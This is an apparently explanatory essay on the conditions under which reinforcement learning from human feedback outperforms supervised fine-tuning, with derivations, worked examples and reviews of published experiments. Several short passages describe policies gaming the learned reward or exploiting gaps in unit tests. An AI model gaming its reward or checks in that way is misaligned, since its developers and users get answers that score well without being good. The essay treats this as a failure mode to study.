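# Conditions under which reinforcement learning from human feedback succeeds

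## What RLHF is and what counts as success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Researchers tried the idea on video games and simulated robots in 2017 and later on text summaries. In 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of RLHF.

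RLHF is expensive and awkward to run. A developer could more simply collect more good answers and train the model to imitate them, so they need a reason to use RLHF instead. Understanding what that reason might be requires knowing what each stage of the training does.

### From a pretrained model to an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting model is fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

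The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or select good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these examples, known as demonstrations, by lowering the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a demonstration from the dataset $D$, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi$ a policy, which for a language model means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The loss is the same one used in pretraining, applied to better text. A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5.

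A policy minimizes the SFT loss by matching the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. If 70% of demonstrators would answer a prompt one way and 30% another, the ideal SFT model gives those answers at the same rates. The loss has terms only for answers that somebody wrote. Other answers lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, and the loss does not distinguish nearly right answers from disgraceful ones among them.

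Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, list three limits of SFT on its own. Good demonstrations are expensive, a model trained on a fixed set of them does not adapt when users' preferences change, and qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. The second limit applies equally to RLHF, since a model of past preferences also becomes outdated. The third is a stronger reason to use RLHF, and a related reason is that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

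The next stage collects comparisons, also called preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record whether this was for the correct name, the caution or the fuller sentence. A model trained on such labels has to infer the reason from many pairs, and it may infer wrongly.

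To turn comparisons into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

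where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. With equal scores people choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1 means that they choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Chess ratings rest on much the same assumption about who beats whom.

The reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Engineers usually build it from a pretrained language model by removing the layer that predicts the next token and putting in its place one that outputs a single number. They then train it to lower the loss

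$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair ranked wrongly with a gap of 1 adds 1.31. Liu and colleagues show that if training changes only the last layer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. A model such as LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features for each answer. In practice, training changes the whole network.

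The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

In the last stage, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The usual algorithm has long been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Most accounts of RLHF treat each prompt as independent and the complete answer as one action with one reward. This is simpler than the setting in most reinforcement learning textbooks, where an agent takes a series of actions and each action changes its situation.

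### The objective and its exact solution

If the algorithm pursued reward alone, it would soon do harm. The reward model has seen a limited number of comparisons, and a policy that moves far enough from familiar text will find answers that score well without being good (over-optimisation). The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which the training began:

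$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers the policy generates, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence.

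This objective has an exact solution, which a few lines of algebra bring out. For a single prompt, write the objective as a sum over answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The second form only moves the reward inside the logarithm. The denominator there looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by it:

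$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

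Suppose that a prompt has just three possible answers, A, B and C, and that the reference model likes the worst one most.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, at a distance of 0.32 nats from the reference. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises the average reward to 1.76 and the distance to 0.92 nats. A policy that always gave answer C would have an average reward of 2 at a distance of 1.61 nats. Each step adds less reward per nat than the one before.

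In this formula, a constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so it doesn't matter that comparisons don't fix the zero of the reward scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β copied from another run means little unless the rewards have the same spread. Training only reweights the answers the reference model already gives, so an answer with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. An answer that starts at one in a million would need a reward about 13β higher than that of answer A, which starts at 0.5, to become equally likely.

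Nobody can carry out this calculation for real text, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ answers of a hundred tokens. PPO and similar algorithms approach the optimum by sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead rearranges the formula to fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Both may stop well short of $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ itself is optimal only under the learned reward, which is not the same as what people want.

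SFT could in principle reach the same distribution. If its demonstrations contain A, B and C in the proportions 18, 29 and 53, the distribution in the fourth column of the table minimises its loss. Mathematically, supervised training can produce any behaviour that RLHF can. The two methods differ in where the target comes from, how much work it takes to specify, and whether training reaches it.

### What counts as success

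An RLHF run succeeds if people prefer the resulting model's answers to those of the best model that supervised training could have produced with similar resources, and if the developer can accept any harm RLHF does to the model's other abilities. Each part of this definition excludes something that people commonly count as success.

A rising reward does not count as success, because the algorithm is designed to increase it. A high score from another language model acting as judge does not count either. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects around the end of April 2024, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert complained about papers in which models of 7 billion parameters appear to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard that uses such a judge. He does not believe that RLHF can do this for a model of that size. The high scores are partly due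 to length. The judge favored long answers, and so many developers had trained their models to produce them that AlpacaEval and WildBench, a similar test, added corrections for length. Lambert contrasts these cases with Starling Beta, a chat model that its makers trained further with a reward model and PPO. It climbed ten places on ChatBotArena, where members of the public vote between answers. Its answers also grew longer, but Lambert thought they did so in a way that helped readers.

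The definition counts a gain in style as a real gain. Some readers will find that too generous, since people who belittle RLHF usually call it "just style transfer". Lambert replies that people value style and that it is hard to separate from content. He notes that observers credited the high ChatBotArena scores of Meta's Llama 3 to its livelier personality. Counting style as a gain seems right if people do prefer the answers. But they might not prefer them after checking the facts, so a developer whose users depend on the facts should use judges who check them.

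Success is measured against the best supervised alternative because any method looks better against a weak baseline. A developer with a set of comparisons can, for example, discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the preferred ones. Lambert warned in *How RLHF actually works* (Interconnects, June 2023) that this can go badly with Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues because many of its preferred answers are muddled. Outperforming SFT on that data would be weak evidence that RLHF outperforms SFT on good answers.

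He also recalls WebGPT, OpenAI's model for answering questions using a web browser. Reinforcement learning did poorly there compared with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n does not change the policy and needs extra computation at every use, so the two methods are not directly comparable. But best-of-n can help diagnose a failure. If it does well and the trained policy does not, the reward model has learned something useful and the optimisation has failed to transfer it to the policy.

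Preference training can improve a model in some respects and make it worse in others. Alibaba reported that DPO improved one Qwen release's results with human judges but lowered its benchmark scores. Interconnects describes this as a pattern in early work of this kind and suggests the data may be the cause. It also notes that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step increased hallucinations (confident false statements) compared with the SFT model. There is no general threshold for acceptable losses, since a chatbot for casual conversation can tolerate some that a medical reference cannot. A developer who sets the limit only after seeing the results will probably choose one that the results meet.

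### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

The reward in this objective need not come from people. For some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the final number with the known solution. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Here $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the rest of the mathematics is unchanged. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts before training, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 would solve it in 65%.

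The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to the sort of answer that raters tend to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem. He said that if training runs for too long, the policy learns to game this proxy. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with an actual reward on a language model in an open domain at scale, and asked how one would objectively score the summary of an article. Liu and colleagues now list reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards among the extensions of RLHF, but that method spread in areas where programs can check answers, and Karpathy's question about summaries is still a fair one.

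The distinction matters because much of the recent evidence about reinforcement learning on language models comes from mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, and only some of it applies to RLHF. An experiment with unit tests can show whether the optimiser benefits from smaller steps or from training on fresh answers from the current policy, but not whether people's comparisons were worth collecting, how noisy they were, or how soon a reward model fitted to them becomes unreliable under optimisation. A policy can exploit gaps in unit tests too, but people can read the tests to look for them, whereas a reward model's faults are spread across billions of parameters.

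### Lambert's two conditions

In a June 2023 essay, Lambert wrote that RLHF will work in the long term when two conditions hold, though he later took back half of this answer. The first condition is that there must be "some signal that applying vanilla supervised learning only does not work", and he names pairwise preference data as that signal. The wording is loose, but judging by the rest of the essay, he seems to mean information that supervised training alone has no good way to use. A comparison marks one answer as worse than another, and the SFT loss has no way to represent that.

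His chief example is safety. A developer takes a request that the model should refuse, pairs the model's answer with a stock refusal, and labels the refusal as better. The later essay adds the converse case. A question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) sounds violent but is harmless, so the helpful answer is preferred and the refusal rejected. Such pairs are easy to produce and directly address the model's mistakes. But they are weaker evidence for the first condition than they seem, because a developer could also write demonstrations that refuse the first request and answer the second. Establishing the condition would require showing that the rejected answers add something to the preferred ones.

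Lambert also suspected that RLHF may excel where the optimisation landscape (the training objective pictured as terrain over the model's parameters) is complex and has to change slowly for training to succeed. He called this second condition path dependency and considered it less important than the first. It means that the final model depends on the order and history of its training as well as on the data and objectives. He illustrated it with a plot from Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI, a method in which a model's judgements, guided by written principles, replace some of the human ones.

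Neither condition had much evidence behind it at the time. Lambert later called the exercise largely qualitative and said the OpenAI and Anthropic papers it drew on were unreproducible. His confirmation came from "a couple of people" at well-known companies, who told him that it checked out.

About ten months later, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the order of importance was "currently flipped" and that he now expected the second condition to matter far more than the first. His reasons came mostly from reasoning and code. Meta had reported that, on difficult reasoning questions, Llama 3 would sometimes produce the right chain of steps but fail to select it, and that training on preference rankings taught it to select correctly. Lambert had also heard people say that PPO learns step-by-step reasoning where DPO does not always do so. Several new papers had also found that fresh data, either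 new answers from the current policy or new labels from a retrained reward model, was important for the best results.

Meta's account fits the table above fairly well. The reference model already produces the right chain of reasoning, answer C, one time in five, and the training makes it common. The account is also consistent with the first essay's caution that RLHF does not add base capabilities such as the ability to code, because a model that sometimes gets the answer right already has the capability but uses it unreliably.

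But the second condition changed as it moved to the top. In 2023 it required a landscape that changes slowly. In 2024 it required "some sort of exploration through online generations", which means that the policy tries out its own answers during training and learns from their scores. Either condition can be met without the other. A developer could change a model slowly through a sequence of supervised stages with no exploration, or let it explore freely in one short run that changes it abruptly. If RLHF beats supervised training on some task, it matters in practice which condition was responsible, because a gradual curriculum is much easier to set up than a reinforcement learning system.

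The two conditions matter at different points in running RLHF. The first matters when deciding whether comparisons would add anything to the existing demonstrations. The second matters later, when choosing whether to fit the policy to a fixed set of comparisons or let it learn from its own samples, and then when setting the size of the steps and the order of the stages.

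## Deciding whether preferences add anything to demonstrations

A developer who already has demonstrations can spend more money on collecting further demonstrations or on paying people to compare the model's answers. Comparisons are the better use of the money if they carry information that demonstrations lack and if the model's answers differ enough in quality for people to notice. The first condition follows largely from the form of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. The second depends on the model and the task, and a developer can check it cheaply before building a reinforcement learning system.

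### What imitation leaves out

The limits of imitation show in its update rule, which Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set beside that of a simple reinforcement learning algorithm:

$$g_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{demonstrators}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad g_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

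The SFT update averages over the demonstrators' answers and raises each one, while the reinforcement learning update averages over the model's own answers and weights each by its reward. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the model has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer. A demonstration of C pushes the three logits by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. The reinforcement learning update pushes them by −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26. SFT therefore lowers B, a decent answer, along with A. Reinforcement learning raises B slightly because its reward of 1 is above the model's average of 0.7.

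Chaudhari and colleagues infer from the form of the gradients that reinforcement learning generalises better and needs fewer samples, but they report no experiment. However, a reward is a single number for the whole answer and doesn't show which parts raised or lowered it, whereas a demonstration provides a target for every token.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, draws a similar argument from learning theory. A careless teacher who only gives examples can leave out an important one, and the student may then settle on a wrong rule. A student who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong can discover the mistake. This assumes a truthful teacher, and it helps only with the mistakes the student happens to propose. Goldberg gives less weight to the common complaint that SFT penalises valid paraphrases of the demonstrated answer. He agrees that it does,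 but notes that supervised training works well anyway.

Imitation also has trouble with the overall quality of an answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the likelihood objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between synonyms. If a summary has to give the day of a meeting and the model assigns equal probability to "Tuesday" and "Thursday", the loss on that token is the same as if it had split the probability equally between "big" and "large". In addition, SFT always trains the model to continue text that a person wrote, but in use the model continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into a context that no demonstration covers.

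Two observations suggest that this mismatch matters in practice. Stiennon and colleagues used a supervised model's log probability to predict which of two good summaries people would prefer. It was right no more than 50% of the time, and larger supervised models did not reliably do better than small ones, while the reward models were right 62% of the time on the same kind of pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the SFT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT paper) for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving, so stopping when the loss was lowest would have produced a worse model.

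### Matching the demonstrators and exceeding them

If a model reproduced its demonstrators' distribution exactly, people would prefer its answers to the demonstrators' half the time. More data and a bigger network bring the model closer to that point but don't train it to go past it. The loss penalises a model for improving on its demonstrators. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations for some prompt are poor. A model that also gives poor answers 10% of the time has a loss of 0.33 on the choice between good and poor answers. A better model that gives poor answers only 1% of the time has a loss of 0.47, because it assigns a lower probability to the poor demonstrations.

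SFT and RLHF use the KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimises the divergence from the demonstrators to the model, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something demonstrators write. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything they do, good and bad. RLHF minimises the divergence from the model to the optimal policy of the previous section, which can stay small even if the model gives almost no probability to many of the answers that people write. If a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a poor one 0, and the reference model gives poor answers 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives them 1.5% of the time. Concentrating probability in this way reduces diversity and helps only as far as the reward is right.

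Developers can partly get around the limit without preferences by sampling at low temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable answers. If demonstrators make different mistakes but agree on what is right, the most probable answer may be better than the average demonstration. Low-temperature sampling fails where the common answer is mediocre and the best answer is rare.

### Does imitation teach a model to make things up?

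John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more specific argument against imitation in a talk on truthfulness, which The Decoder summarised and Goldberg expanded. He treats a pretrained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as practice in using them. If a demonstration answers a question about the genre of Star Wars with "Sci-Fi", the model almost certainly stored that fact in pretraining, so the update strengthens a habit of reporting stored facts. If another demonstration correctly names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has no stored knowledge of the film, the update still makes a confident answer more likely. The model then learns to answer other questions confidently even when it lacks the relevant facts.

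The person writing the demonstration cannot tell these cases apart, because nobody has a list of what the model has learned. The problem is worse when developers use a stronger model's answers as demonstrations. Training a small model on ChatGPT's output would teach it to assert facts that only ChatGPT has learned, and Goldberg adds that the small model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

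In reinforcement learning the model produces its own guess, and a false guess gets a bad score. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for an error. If these are +1, 0 and −3, for example, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - 3(1-p)$ from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. The reward therefore trains the model to answer when it is more than 75% sure, and nobody has to know in advance which questions those are. This works only if the model sometimes says "I don't know" during training, so it usually needs some demonstrations of abstaining first.

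A developer could sample the SFT model several times on each question and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for the questions it usually gets wrong. Goldberg's conclusion that truthful answers to knowledge questions require reinforcement learning is therefore too strong. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, support Goldberg's diagnosis. They found that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. But they suggest changing how those examples are supervised, which a developer can do within SFT.

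The argument also depends on a reward that detects falsehood, and Schulman himself doubted that RLHF had one. He said that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. He also said that raters often lacked the information to verify a claim, and that the training relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large score gap means that people agree about which answer is better. An ugly but harmless formatting error can therefore produce a larger gap than a serious mistake that most raters miss.

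InstructGPT's hallucination results bear little on Goldberg's argument, because they cover only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text supplied in the prompt. The model needs no stored facts for these tasks, and Goldberg had limited his claim to questions that do need them. Ouyang and colleagues stress the improvement over GPT-3, from hallucinations on 41% of the relevant prompts to 21%, but their chart also shows that the model hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the step before it. One reader cited this chart against Goldberg's essay, and another replied that the paper's appendix shows SFT ahead only at the largest model size.

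TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, comes closer. InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, except for the smallest, which did slightly worse. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the trained models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, which is consistent with the argument. But these gains are over GPT-3, so they combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning.

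The rise in closed-domain errors may have a simpler cause. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A summary with an invented but plausible detail could easily have looked more helpful. In Interconnects, Lambert adds that raters readily notice repeated phrases, silly formatting and forgotten context, and that people sometimes count the removal of these flaws as "fewer hallucinations". Developers should not expect comparisons to reduce false statements unless the raters check facts.

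### The head-to-head results of 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues took 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had also written short summaries. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the summaries, fitted a reward model to about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, and optimised against it with PPO. After PPO, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time, while perfect imitation would reach 50%. Labelers gave the top score for overall quality to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of that size, and 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries.

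The trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After a correction for length, people still preferred the PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The supervised baseline, though, learned from lower-quality data. It imitated summaries that Reddit users had written under their own posts, while the comparisons came from paid labelers whom the researchers trained, monitored and corrected over thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equal amount of good demonstrations, and they left that test to later work. Their experiment shows that comparisons added a great deal to mediocre demonstrations, but not that the same labelers would have helped less by writing summaries.

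InstructGPT had better demonstrators. About 40 contractors wrote answers for the SFT stage, which used some 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, a gap of about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The largest InstructGPT won 85% against GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. People who had contributed no training data had similar preferences.

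Only the 73% figure bears on what preferences add, because the other two include the benefit of SFT. It is also fairly hard to attribute this result to a poorly tuned baseline, since Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score. But the ranking stage again used labour that the SFT stage did not, and no arm of the experiment used that labour to collect more demonstrations. Pretrained models and demonstration sets have also become much better since GPT-3, so preferences may now add more or less after SFT than they did then.

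### Training on the preferred answers alone

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, worked out how much SFT on the preferred answers can achieve when both answers in each pair come from the model itself. Let $q(y)$ be the chance that answer $y$ beats another answer drawn at random from the same model. The average of $q$ must be one half. An answer appears among the winners in proportion to $\pi(y)\,q(y)$, so a model that imitates the winners perfectly beats the original model with probability

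$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]} = \frac{\tfrac14 + \mathrm{Var}(q)}{\tfrac12} = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The gain from preferences therefore depends entirely on how much the model's answers vary in their chance of being preferred. If people like all the answers equally, that variance is zero and so is the gain.

In the three-answer example, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C chances of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76 of beating a random answer. Training on the winners changes the answers' probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. A, the worst answer, is still the most common, because it is often compared with a copy of itself, which guarantees a win for A, and it occasionally beats a better answer through a careless judgement. The new model beats the old one 55% of the time. The RLHF optimum would beat the old model 63% of the time at β = 1 and 71% at β = 0.5.

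A model trained with one round of this method can win at most two thirds of comparisons, however good the judges are. If three answers are sampled and each pair is compared once, at most one answer can beat both others. The chance that a given answer does so, which is the average of $q^2$, is therefore at most one third, and dividing by one half gives two thirds. A stricter filter raises this limit. For example, keeping the best of eight answers discards far more mediocre ones than keeping the better of two. Zhang and Ranganath recommend both a stricter filter and more varied answers to filter. If the winning answers come from a stronger model, the calculation no longer applies, and SFT on them is ordinary imitation of a better teacher.

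In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, the advantage of RLHF was much smaller than the theory allows. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two public datasets and used another trained model as the judge in place of humans. SFT on preferred answers performed about as the formula predicts. RLHF's win rate over the starting model ranged from 55% to 70% depending on β and the dataset, well below what its objective permits. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the shortfall to optimisation, because replacing the learned reward with the judge itself did not help and runs with better training loss tended to have better win rates. With a weak optimiser, a developer who uses the rejected answers may gain little over SFT on the preferred answers alone.

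### When demonstrations are enough

The best-known case for stopping at SFT is *LIMA*, in which Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. Zhou and colleagues proposed that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use.

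InstructGPT offers some support for the idea that the choice of demonstrations matters more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, and both models did worse than the one trained on their contractors' much smaller set. However, *LIMA*'s comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 43% includes ties, so judges strictly preferred GPT-4 on the other 57%. The competing models also began from different pretrained models, and the comparison did not test whether preference training would improve LIMA. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, later found that performance on reasoning tasks kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only style.

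A second dispute is over whether SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted to the new rule and those trained with SFT alone did not, although SFT was still useful beforehand to settle the format of the answers. Lin and colleagues (2025) replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the failure came from training on one fixed wording of the instructions. With varied instructions and demonstrations that included the reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. Narrow demonstrations therefore seem to explain part of the first result. Both papers use games that a program can score, so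 neither tests what human preferences would add.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much reinforcement learning adds after supervised fine-tuning. They built 1,877 synthetic problems in which a model must diagnose a broken training run on graphics processors. A program scored the answers and gave partial credit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 perfect answers, then ran 60 steps of GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average.

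| Training | Score on hard problems | Score on shifted problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

In the main comparison on the hard problems, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100 to SFT, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On the shifted problems, which came from the same generators with altered wording and variants, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Comparing only the whole pipeline with the untrained model might have led a reader to credit reinforcement learning with part of a gain of more than 50 points that came almost entirely from demonstrations.

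The conditions favoured SFT about as much as they could. The demonstrations came from the generator that made the problems and were always right, which no human demonstrator can match. The reinforcement learning run was short, with one random seed and one small model. The experiment used no human preferences, so the result is weak evidence about tone or helpfulness.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that the gain was small because the SFT model's errors varied too little. SFT left about 17 points of possible improvement on the hard problems. But on 95 of the 160 problems that the SFT model had not mastered, three sampled answers all received the same score because the model made the same mistake every time. When every answer in a group scores the same, none exceeds the average, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Sagtani and Garg have not tested this hypothesis by building tasks with more variable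 errors, but it agrees with Zhang and Ranganath's formula, in which the gain from preferred answers also vanishes when the model's answers are equally good or equally bad.

### A test to run first

A developer can test for this variation before paying for a full set of comparisons. The test requires the best available SFT model, a few hundred prompts from the intended use, and judges like those who would label the training data. For each prompt, the model writes nine answers at the sampling temperature that training would use. One judge picks the best of the first eight. A second judge then chooses between that pick and the ninth answer, shown in random order, without knowing which is which. The second judge is needed because the first will pick a favourite even if the eight answers don't really differ in quality.

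If the second judge prefers the pick about half the time, the model's answers don't differ in any way that people agree on. With 400 prompts the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points, so 52% is no evidence of usable variation, while 65% is good evidence.

Some arithmetic shows what a given amount of variation is worth. Suppose that the quality of the model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The best of eight draws then lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. To find how far this selection moves the model, let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that a given answer beats. A single draw is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so that

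$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which for $n = 8$ is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats.

| Answers drawn | Average gain, in standard deviations | KL, in nats | Wins over a fresh answer with perfect judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.50 | 97% |

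Best-of-eight sampling gives a fair estimate of what RLHF could achieve. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy multiplies that distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$, which raises its mean by $s^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. The largest possible gain at a given KL is therefore $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or 1.55 standard deviations at 1.2 nats, the KL of best-of-eight. Picking the best of eight samples achieves more than nine tenths of that gain without any training.

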